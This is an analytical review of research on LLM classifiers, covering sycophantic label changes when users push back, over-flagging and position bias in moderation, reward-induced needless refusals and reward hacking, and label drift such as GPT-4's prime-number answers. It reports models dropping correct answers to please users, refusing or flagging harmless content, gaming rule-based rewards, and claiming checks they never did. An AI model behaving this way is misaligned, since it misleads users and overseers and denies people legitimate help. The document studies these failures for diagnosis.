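A simple test of sycophancy in a classifier is to ask for a label and then challenge it. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, did this in 67,640 conversations with ten models. The seven tasks included spotting logical fallacies and checking summaries against their sources. The models always wrote their most probable next word, so random sampling cannot explain the changes. On average, they changed 46% of their labels and lost 17 points of accuracy. GPT-4 changed 13% of its labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo 60% and Claude 1.3 62%. The wording of the challenge mattered a great deal:

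| Challenge | Labels changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 points |
| Doubt from a user who claims a PhD in linguistics | 47.0% | −17.9 points |
| Doubt that the user attributes to a teacher | 54.4% | −22.8 points |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 points |

All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong labels than of their correct ones, but accuracy still fell because they started with more correct labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo started with about 71 correct labels in 100. It changed 55% of the correct labels, or 39, and 80% of the wrong ones, or 23. Even if all 23 had become correct, its accuracy would have dropped to 55%.

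A challenge can also shift a classifier's errors in one direction. About 95% of GPT-4's changed judgements about summaries went from "inconsistent" to "consistent", while 78% of Gemini Pro's went the other way. A challenge would therefore tend to make GPT-4 miss more inconsistent summaries and Gemini Pro wrongly flag more consistent ones.

A challenge also gives the model a second look at the item, so not every changed label is due to the user's opinion. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) isolated the opinion more strictly by presenting each multiple-choice question with and without one extra line, such as "I think the answer is B", and reading the label probabilities directly. The control was a line that only mentions B as one of the options. This neutral mention produced between half and all of the shift that a professor's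 endorsement of B produced. Without the control, a researcher would mistake much of that shift for deference.

Yao and colleagues also distinguish the size of the shift from the model's initial lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer against the suggested one. Suppose a user's opinion lowers the log-odds by 1.5. A model that starts with 70% on its own answer drops to 34% and changes its label, while a model that starts with 95% drops to 81% and keeps it. Only the first model looks sycophantic, although the opinion shifted both by the same amount.

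Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of about 2 to 20. A larger lead protects an answer from helpful corrections as much as from bad suggestions.

A large lead in label probability protected an answer much less when the user's suggestion came after it. When the line "I think the answer is B" came before the question and B was wrong, the chat models adopted B on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. When the same line came as a reply to their answer, the figure was 61% to 100%, and several models gave up nearly all of their most confident answers. Label probabilities from the first answer are therefore a poor guide to whether these models will keep it.

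### Which training stage adds sycophancy

Some developers release a checkpoint after every stage of training, so researchers can test whether preference training is to blame. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three such series before and after preference training:

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer dropped after rebuttals | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
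| Agreement with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Sycophancy in personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Before this training, the instruction-tuned models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards.

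Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in the same model, with DPO raising the share of correct answers it dropped under challenge from 12% to 32%. The challenges were short, and every model in the study answered the questions correctly at first. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with citations. These already pushed the rate to 60% before DPO, which left less room for an increase.

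Blank and colleagues traced the increase mainly to how OLMo 3's developers made the comparisons. In nearly half of them, the chosen response came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and training with the chosen and rejected responses swapped gave 0.6%.

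Yet the comparisons don't appear to favour agreeing with the user. About 6% of both chosen and rejected responses agreed with a stance the user had taken, and removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not reduce sycophancy. DPO seems to have taught the model a general difference between the two Qwen models, including behaviour that the examples did not show. Across 15 further pairings, the gap in sycophancy between the two source models explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy. However, larger models tended to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so the pairings don't fully separate the effect of the sycophancy gap from that of the capability gap.

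All three studies found that DPO slightly reduced Tülu 3's tendency to drop correct answers. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu's comparisons with pairs from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled that tendency. Whether preference training amplifies sycophancy therefore depends heavily on the preference data.

Sycophancy may also begin before preference training. Yao and colleagues found that pre-trained models move towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and give more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. The pre-trained models they could test mostly kept their answers when a user objected, while every post-trained version abandoned its answers more often.

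Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, report a sharper contrast between pre-trained and chat models when the prompt contains misleading cues, such as suggested answers and wrongly labelled examples. Four of five pre-trained models changed fewer than 5% as many labels as their chat versions did, but the pre-trained Qwen 2.5 changed more than its chat version. This comparison cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

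Even checkpoints saved between training stages don't fully separate the effects of each stage. Much of today's instruction data comes from chat models that have already been through preference training, so a model may pick up the effects of that training during its own instruction tuning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Current models

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 20 personal decisions with two reasonable options. For example, a user choosing a cat's name asks "Is Luna the better choice?" or says "Luna is the better choice, right?" Parikh asked about both options, so a model's own preference for one option cancels out.

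Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?", but newer ones agree less. Adding it raised agreement by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku, but lowered it by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

This resistance depends on the phrasing. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" reveals the same preference, and it raised agreement by an average of 24 points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Ending the sentence with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement by 27 points. A developer who tested only "right?" could wrongly conclude that the model was no longer sycophantic.

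The choice of neutral question also changes the result. The average effect of "right?" was −7 points compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", but −17 when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?" and the tagged sentence was changed to match. When both versions named the two options, the effect was only −1. None of these decisions has a correct answer, so the test measures how far a judgement follows the user but not how many errors result.

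### A badly chosen reward or overoptimisation

OpenAI's account of the April update fits a badly chosen reward better than overoptimisation. The update changed what training rewarded, and if thumbs-up ratings favour agreement, even light training on them would make a model more agreeable. The updated model did well in A/B tests but gave worse answers, so the company's measures had diverged from quality. A bad reward can cause this with any amount of training.

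OpenAI published no measurements from different points in the training run, so outsiders can't tell whether the answers first improved and then got worse under the new reward. A biased reward and heavy optimisation may both have contributed, since heavy optimisation could have amplified a bias that would have done little harm in a shorter run.

OpenAI did not disclose how much weight the thumbs signal had, how many ratings it used, or what the primary signal was. It called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from training runs that left out one change at a time, so readers cannot separate the effects of the ratings, the memory feature and the newer data.

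It is also unclear what was new about the ratings. The April statement describes them as an ordinary part of training, while the May statement says the update added a reward based on them. Neither statement gives a sycophancy score for either version, or says whether factual answers and labels changed along with the tone.

OpenAI could resolve much of this by repeating the training without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, and by testing several checkpoints from the original run on the same questions with and without a user's opinion in the prompt.

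## Hate speech, moderation and moral judgement

A reward model that favours the more cautious label could make a chat model flag harmless posts when used for moderation. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, found many such errors in tests of implicit hate speech, which conveys hostility towards a group without slurs or other openly hateful words.

They tested Llama-2-7b-chat, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5-Turbo on three datasets, Latent Hatred, SBIC and ToxiGen, after removing statements with profanity. Half of the remaining statements in each test were hateful. The prompts contained six labelled examples and came in five forms:

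- a yes/no question
- a choice between "A: Yes" and "B: No"
- a gap to fill with "hateful" or "neutral"
- a yes/no question followed by an explanation
- a yes/no question followed by the name of the targeted group

The results give precision, the share of flagged statements that really are hateful, and recall, the share of hateful statements that the model flags. When half of the statements are hateful, these two numbers determine the false-alarm rate:

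false-alarm rate = recall · (1 − precision) / precision

Recall above precision means that the model flags more than half of all statements, and so more than are hateful. On Latent Hatred, the hardest dataset, some of the results were:

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, gap to fill | 60% | 93% | 63% | 7% |
| Llama 2, explanation | 65% | 61% | 33% | 39% |
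| Mixtral, A or B | 52% | 99.5% | 93% | 0.5% |
| Mixtral, explanation | 62% | 81% | 51% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5, A or B | 70% | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5, yes or no | 76% | 63% | 20% | 37% |

Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 points with all five prompts, and Llama 2's by up to 33 points. Only GPT-3.5 usually had somewhat higher precision than recall, so it tended to miss hateful statements instead of flagging harmless ones.

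Zhang and colleagues blame the false alarms on harmless statements that mention a sensitive group or topic. Their example is a news headline, "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports a crime without expressing hatred. The harmless statements in ToxiGen rarely combine such groups and topics, and the models flagged far fewer of them. But the datasets differ in other ways too, so a stricter test would keep the headline and change only the group it names.

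The form of the prompt also mattered. When Mixtral had to choose between A and B, it flagged every statement in SBIC, hateful or not, but only 16% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. A general tendency towards caution cannot explain both results.

The models' stated confidence stayed mostly between 70% and 80%, whether the task was easy or hard. As a result, Llama 2 looked well calibrated on Latent Hatred (ECE 0.081) and poorly calibrated on the much easier ToxiGen (ECE 0.181). The models may have copied the confidences in the prompt's six examples, which ranged from 60% to 90% and averaged 73%.

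### Opposite errors on the same items

More recent models differ in the kind of error they make. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combined seven safety benchmarks into a single test, with about 200 items from each and roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. The items include requests to chatbots, descriptions of moral and immoral acts, and statements about social groups. The model chooses (A) to flag an item or (B) to pass it. Hu then fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured calibration on the other half:

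| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE before | Temperature | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.198 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.169 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.125 | 5.9 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.194 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.125 | 2.7 | 0.048 |

All six models were overconfident, and temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At a temperature of 9, a probability of 99% becomes 62%. Scaling doesn't change the labels, so Llama still flags 85% of harmless items.

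Harmful posts are much rarer on most platforms than in this test. If 50 of 1,000 posts were harmful, Llama would flag 46 of them and about 806 harmless posts, while OLMo would flag 23 harmful posts and about 93 harmless ones. Human review helps some models more than others. When people check the half of the items on which a model is least confident, Gemma's error rate on the other half is 8%, compared with 17% on all items, and OLMo's is 25%, compared with 32%.

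Much of the contrast between Llama and OLMo depends on the letters. Hu repeated part of the test with the letters exchanged, so that B meant "flag". Averaged over the three benchmarks in this repeat, the error rates are:

| Model | False alarms, A = flag | False alarms, B = flag | Misses, A = flag | Misses, B = flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 37% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 8% | 6% | 25% |
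| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 14% | 25% | 20% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6% | 36% | 43% | 12% |

When the letters A and B are swapped, Llama and OLMo have almost the same average error rates. Llama evidently favours A and OLMo favours B. Llama's largest change was on XSTest, a prompt set that includes harmless prompts resembling dangerous ones, where its false-alarm rate fell from 97% to 33%. Rewording the instructions without swapping the letters also lowered the rate, to 49%.

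Hu reports a position bias only in Gemma and OLMo, because only in those two models did the exchange change whether false alarms or misses were more common. But Llama's false-alarm rate changed more than either of theirs. It started so high that false alarms still outnumbered misses after the exchange.

A developer can cancel a constant bias toward one answer letter by asking each question twice, with the letters' meanings swapped, and averaging the log-odds of "flag". Suppose a comment's log-odds would be −1 without the bias, and the bias adds 3 to the log-odds of A. The log-odds of "flag" are then 2 (a probability of 88%) when A means "flag" and −4 (2%) when B does. The average of the two log-odds is −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27%.

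### Reasoning models and guard models

Hu also tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It wrongly flagged 17% of harmless items and missed 21% of harmful ones, with an ECE of 0.109 before any rescaling. Its errors were much more balanced than those of the ordinary chat version, a change that temperature scaling could not have produced. However, the distilled model reasoned before answering, while the ordinary one answered at once, so the comparison doesn't show whether the training or the reasoning made the difference.

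Developers also fine-tune language models specifically for moderation, and call them guard models. On the six benchmarks that suit them, four guard models compared with the average general-purpose model as follows:

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose average | 33% | 18% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 0.178 |
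| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 0.076 |

ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, largely because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard and Aegis did well on both missed harm and false alarms, but each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks. The guard models also answered in their own formats, such as "safe" or "unsafe", so a preference for the letter A could not inflate their false alarms as it did Llama's.

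### Why these errors cannot be traced to alignment

Neither study compared a model with its own pre-trained version, so neither can show that alignment caused the errors. Aligned models also make different kinds of errors. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both went through RLHF, but Llama 2 mostly flagged harmless statements as hateful, while GPT-3.5 mostly missed hateful ones. Zhang and colleagues specify the chat version of Llama but identify Mixtral only by its size, so it is unclear whether Mixtral had been aligned. They suggest teaching models about difficult harmless statements during RLHF, but did not test this.

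When He and colleagues compared toxicity labels before and after alignment, they did not separate false alarms from misses. A reward that always favours "flag" would lower the threshold for flagging regardless of which letter stood for "flag", so it cannot explain the part of Llama's over-flagging that disappeared when the letters changed.

### Moral judgements at each stage of training

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) made a comparison that the moderation studies lack, testing the same models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after preference training. They used three pre-trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Llama. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO.

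The moral judgement test consisted of 983 descriptions of morally wrong acts, and the models had to say whether each act was against human morality. The pre-trained models wrongly answered "no" 56.8% of the time on average. This error rate fell during fine-tuning and again during preference training, to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. The models may have become better at recognising wrong acts, or they may just have become more likely to call any act wrong. The test can't distinguish between the two because it included no acceptable acts, so a model that called every act wrong would have had a perfect score.

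In a second test, Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 social groups. The share they agreed with rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the models learned sycophancy from data that rewarded helpfulness.

A growing tendency to answer "yes" would explain both results, because "yes" is always right in the moral test and always wrong in the stereotype test. Researchers could check this by adding acceptable acts to the moral test and also asking the reverse question, whether an act is morally acceptable.

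Such a habit would not explain a third result, a 25% relative fall in accuracy on TruthfulQA, where the model chose among four or five answers. This fall also happened mostly during fine-tuning, so for stereotypes and truthfulness, most of the harm came before any reward was involved. The experiment had no measurements within a stage, so it cannot show whether any judgement improved and then got worse as PPO or DPO went on.

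### Dialect before and after preference training

A model may also judge people by how they write. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, studied how preference training affects a model's associations with African American English and Standard American English. They placed tweets in prompts such as "He says '…'. He is" and measured the probability of personality traits as the next word. In one test, each tweet had a counterpart with the same meaning in the other dialect. A trait's association score is the average of

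log[ p(trait | African American English) / p(trait | Standard American English) ]

A positive score means the model links the trait more strongly with African American English. Barnhart and colleagues call these associations covert because the prompt never mentions race. They tested overt bias separately by naming racial groups.

Before preference training, Llama 3 8B linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. Training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data barely changed this pattern, whether it used DPO, the related method ORPO, or RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm with a separate reward model. Mistral started with a different pattern, which DPO also left largely intact. Training for three passes instead of one or using other preference datasets made little difference. Overt associations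 changed more, but those measurements were noisy because few names for racial groups were available.

The formula for labels gives one reason covert associations might persist. Suppose the log-odds of "rude" against "polite" are 0.5 after a tweet in African American English and 0.1 after its counterpart. If the reward for "polite" is 0.2 higher in both cases and β = 0.1, both log-odds fall by 2. The model then describes both writers as polite far more often, but the difference of 0.4 between the dialects remains. Only a reward that treats the dialects differently can remove that difference, and ordinary preference data contain few comparisons that would train a reward model to do so.

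The experiments used low-rank adapters, which may have limited how much the models could change. Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more post-training at Meta, showed a flatter pattern, but it linked nearly all traits more strongly with Standard American English. The results are probabilities of trait words, not toxicity labels, and Hu gives no error rates by dialect, so it is unknown whether the associations make the tested models flag one dialect more often.

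### Rewards that make refusal pay

To show that a reward causes over-caution, researchers need to vary the reward and keep the starting model the same. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each model sees an image and a question and must either answer or refuse, which amounts to classifying the request as safe or risky. The rewards came from fixed rules instead of human preferences. The first set of rules gave these scores:

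| Request | Refusing | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

These scores favour the right decision on every clearly risky or harmless request, but they encourage too much refusal when the model is unsure. If a request is risky with probability p and otherwise harmless, the average reward is 3p − 1.5(1 − p) for refusing and the negative of that for answering. Refusing therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is above one third.

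Under the reward rules, a model that ignored both the image and the question would score higher by refusing every request than by answering every request if more than 33% of requests were risky. In the training data without ambiguous requests, 36% were risky. The rules also subtracted 0.01 per word, which lowers the threshold to 23% if answers are 90 words longer than refusals.

A much larger model from the same family classified 42.6% of the smallest model's responses as reward hacking, a category that includes needless refusals, stock phrases and answers that ignore the image. Adding ambiguous requests to the training and test data raised the share to 48.1%. For the largest model, trained without ambiguous requests, the share was 18.3%, but 54.9% of its responses were judged worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning.

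A second set of rules lowered the shares, excluding ambiguous requests, to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest. These rules slightly penalised refusing an ambiguous request and added up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer. The scores for refusing and answering alone would still make refusal the better choice above a risk of 36%, almost the same threshold as before. Most of the improvement on clear requests therefore probably came from the reward for using words from the reference answer.

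This is direct evidence that a lopsided reward can produce needless refusals. A badly chosen reward explains the result better than overoptimisation in the strict sense, because the quality of the smallest model's responses fell steadily from the start of training with the first rules, even as its reward rose. The experiment also cannot show that the developers of Llama or Mixtral used rewards with this imbalance.

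### Refusal as a toxicity detector

A tendency to refuse can also be useful for classification. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, used Llama-2-Chat to find toxic conversations in training data. They showed the model a conversation, asked whether it was safe to write the next turn, and flagged the conversation if the probability of "no" was at least 50%. They averaged the results over ten wordings of the prompt. The method requires no further training.

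On 24,000 conversations, half of them offensive, the results were as follows. F1 combines precision and recall in one score.

| Classifier | Recall | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 82% | 2.5% | 89% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 86% | 2.1% | 91% |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 73% | 7.2% | 80% |
| Vicuna 13B | 68% | 13.4% | 74% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 55% | 0.5% | 71% |
| Google's Perspective | 52% | 0.4% | 68% |

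Vicuna was never trained against a reward model, so its lower score suggests that Llama-2-Chat's safety training helped. But this version of Vicuna is built on the first Llama, not Llama 2, and the pre-trained Llama 2 was not tested. The two commercial services also raised very few false alarms, and Perspective, which gives a probability, could have caught more toxic conversations with a lower threshold.

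The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless items here, but at least 33% of those in Latent Hatred. Much of the difference comes from the harmless conversations here, which were taken from PersonaChat, a collection of small talk between paid participants playing invented characters. Little of it resembles a headline about vandals. A model can separate small talk from abuse and still misjudge a factual statement about a sensitive subject.

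### Written rules and fixed categories

Some over-flagging occurs because the model does not know which rules to apply. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that they had labelled themselves. They first gave models only the names and short descriptions of the moderation labels, then added the principles behind the policy, detailed rules, or both. Under one of these rules, crude language expressing excitement or exasperation is not "rude" unless it attacks a person or group.

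Given only short descriptions, the models flagged many more randomly chosen posts than the human annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, the four strongest models flagged none of 1,000 posts from verified organisations, including news outlets.

A model that flags fewer posts can miss more of the harmful ones. Given the full policy, Google's open model Gemma 4 caught 67% of the harmful posts in the random sample, and 42% of its flags were correct. Given past moderation decisions as examples instead of the policy, it caught 92%, but only 31% of its flags were correct. Fewer than 30 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, so the gap between 67% and 92% is about six posts.

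Fine-tuning for safety can make a model less able to follow a new policy. Majumdar and colleagues compared Llama Guard 4 with Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it came from. When both were given Bluesky's policy, the guard caught 50% of the harmful posts in a random sample and Scout caught 83%. The guard also flagged 4.5% of the posts from verified organisations, and Scout flagged 2.0%. When the guard used its own built-in categories, it caught only 42% of the harmful posts in the random sample and flagged 15.3% of the posts from verified organisations. The guard is much smaller than Scout, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, the low false-alarm rates of guard models in Hu's test may not hold on a platform whose rules differ from the categories they learned.

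## Unstable labels in restaurant reviews and prime numbers

A chat model can give the same text different labels when a user repeats the request, rewords it or moves to a newer version of the model. *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) calls this the model variability problem. It lists twelve causes of the problem in sentiment analysis, which sorts texts into positive and negative, and includes RLHF among them. The paper illustrates the problem with two small tests on restaurant reviews, but neither test isolates the effect of RLHF.

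### One review scored 100 times

The reviews come from a set of 474 that 132 TripAdvisor users wrote about four London restaurants. In the first test, the researchers asked GPT-4o 100 times to rate one review from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). The ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. A company that counted every rating above 0.5 as positive would sometimes have labelled this review positive and sometimes negative.

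They do not report the sampling temperature, which matters because random sampling alone can produce such a range. If a model gives some probability to each of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it will output all four over enough runs, with or without RLHF. The spread may be appropriate for a review that mixes praise with complaints.

The second test ran Mixtral 8x22B on every review of one restaurant, The Wolseley, with two prompts. One prompt asked for a label (positive, neutral or negative) and the other for a score between 0 and 1. Some reviews labelled negative had fairly high scores, and some labelled positive had low ones. These contradictions could come from the difference between the prompts or from random sampling. Running each prompt twice would have shown how often the model's answers change when the prompt stays the same.

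Preference training often makes repeated runs agree more because it sharpens the label probabilities. The fairly mild overconfidence that He and colleagues found on film reviews is a shift towards sharper probabilities. Training can make runs less consistent if the reward favours a label to which the model had given a lower probability. However, RLHF more naturally explains why labels change between versions of a model than why they change between runs.

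### The two surveys behind the claim

For their claim about RLHF, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues rely on two surveys of uncertainty in language models. They write that the first, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2024), shows RLHF models shifting their sentiment predictions unpredictably. The survey does not show this. In one sentence of the 2025 revision, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues write that RLHF generally makes a model's confidence less well calibrated, and they cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, whose calibration charts come from exam questions. They mention sentiment analysis only as an application. They also list several studies that used reinforcement learning to make a model's stated confidence more accurate.

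A model can also be poorly calibrated without being unstable, for example if it gives the same wrong label with 99% confidence in every run.

The second survey, *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), does name RLHF as a source of uncertainty, for two reasons. Annotators are inconsistent and biased, which a reward model may exaggerate, and people and models interpret guidelines differently. Both reasons are plausible, but the survey contains no experiment and no sentiment test. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite it for the claim that safety filters and ethical constraints can distort sentiment labels, but its section on alignment does not discuss this. Beigi and colleagues warn that no method can yet determine how much each source of uncertainty contributes for a given model and task.

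### Prime numbers in March and June 2023

A test using prime numbers gives better evidence that a model's labels can change after release. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of their paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, according to Fortune (2023).

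All 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. The models mostly didn't do the checks they described in their written reasoning. In one example, the March version of GPT-4 listed the primes it needed to divide by, then, without doing any of the divisions, said that none of them divided the number.

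The table shows what happens if a model ignores the number and says "prime" at a fixed rate:

| How often the model says "prime" | Accuracy on primes | Accuracy on composites | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 50% |
| 2.4% | 2.4% | 97.6% | 50% |

A small change inside the model could cause such a switch. Suppose a model gives every number a 55% chance of being prime and always writes the more probable answer. Lowering the log-odds of "prime" by 0.4 reduces that chance to 45%, so every answer changes to "composite". Under the formula for labels with β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.04 would produce this shift. Accuracy on a test containing only primes would fall from 100% to zero, while accuracy on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites would stay at 50%.

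Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test, and on this version GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If half of the numbers were prime, a model that always answered "composite" would score about the same as GPT-4 did in June. The March result is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that all four models were equally bad. Under the same assumption, if GPT-4 again recognised 97.6% of the primes in March, it must have classified roughly 70% of the composites correctly.

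The choice of composite numbers may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so the models could not recognise a composite number by its last digit. An ordinary sample includes many even numbers, which are easy to recognise as composite. The March version may therefore have had some real skill on easy numbers that the June version no longer showed.

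Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to another change in behaviour. The June version of GPT-4 often gave no step-by-step reasoning when they asked for it. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw it answer only yes or no. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come from pre-training, from its behaviour, which developers change often and cheaply through fine-tuning. In their view, the study showed changed behaviour but no loss of capability. A developer whose product relied on the yes/no answers would have had wrong labels whether or not the model had lost capability.

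The coding test in the first version of the study had a similar weakness. It checked only whether a reply would run as a program exactly as written. The June version of GPT-4 added text around its code, so its replies failed even where the code may have been correct.

The reason for the change is not public. OpenAI declined to comment on the study to Scientific American, though it had acknowledged in July 2023 that a new version might do worse on some tasks while improving on most measures. Zou told Fortune that outsiders did not know how the model or its training data had changed. Kapoor suggested that the fine-tuning data after March might have contained fewer primes, which would have changed the default answer. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested that efforts to make the model safer might have affected its other capabilities. Preference training could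 have caused either change, but so could supervised fine-tuning. Nobody outside the company has the reward scores needed to test for overoptimisation.

### Four kinds of variation

To find out why a label changed, a researcher has to vary one thing at a time:

| What varies | What stays fixed | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Model version, prompt, settings | Share of items with the same label in all runs |
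| Prompt | Model version, settings | Disagreement between wordings, compared with disagreement between runs of one wording |
| Training seed | Starting model, data, training method | Share of items on which equally accurate models disagree |
| Model version | Items, prompt, settings | Changed labels, false-alarm rate and miss rate |

At a temperature of zero, a model should in theory produce the same output every time, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. In practice it often does not. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have removed all randomness. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. They suspect this happens because servers process data from several requests together to save computation, in which case the variation will not disappear soon.

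They also propose two measures of stability. TARr@N is the share of items for which all N raw outputs are identical, and TARa@N is the share for which all N extracted answers are identical. TARa@N suits classification better because it ignores differences in wording, but its value depends heavily on N. If a model samples a label with 90% probability, two runs agree 82% of the time, but ten runs all agree only 35% of the time.

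A model's overall success rate can stay stable while its results on individual items change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), researchers had GPT-5, whose temperature users cannot set, write test cases for 43 requirements in three separate runs. Its success rate stayed close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the requirements.

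Measuring the effect of a prompt's wording requires several runs of each prompt. Suppose two runs of the same prompt disagree on 6% of reviews, and runs of two different prompts disagree on 15%. The wording then accounts for about 9 points of the disagreement. With a single run of each prompt, a researcher would attribute all 15 points to the wording. The Mixtral test had this problem. It also compared labels with scores, although nobody had established which scores Mixtral would count as negative.

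**Training seeds.** The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned the same pre-trained model 40 times with different seeds. The models' accuracies were similar, but they often gave conflicting predictions for the same input, which the researchers call fine-tuning multiplicity. The inputs were rows from tables, rewritten as sentences. Some of the results were:

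| Dataset | Training examples | Average accuracy | Inputs on which at least two models conflict | Average disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 64 | 78% | 6% | 2% |
| Adult | 512 | 85% | 11% | 7% |
| German Credit | 512 | 72% | 23% | 7% |
| Diabetes | 64 | 71% | 29% | 10% |

Adding models can raise the share of inputs with any conflict but not lower it, since one model in 40 giving a different label is enough. A developer who replaces one model with another trained on a different seed should expect a change closer to the figures in the last column.

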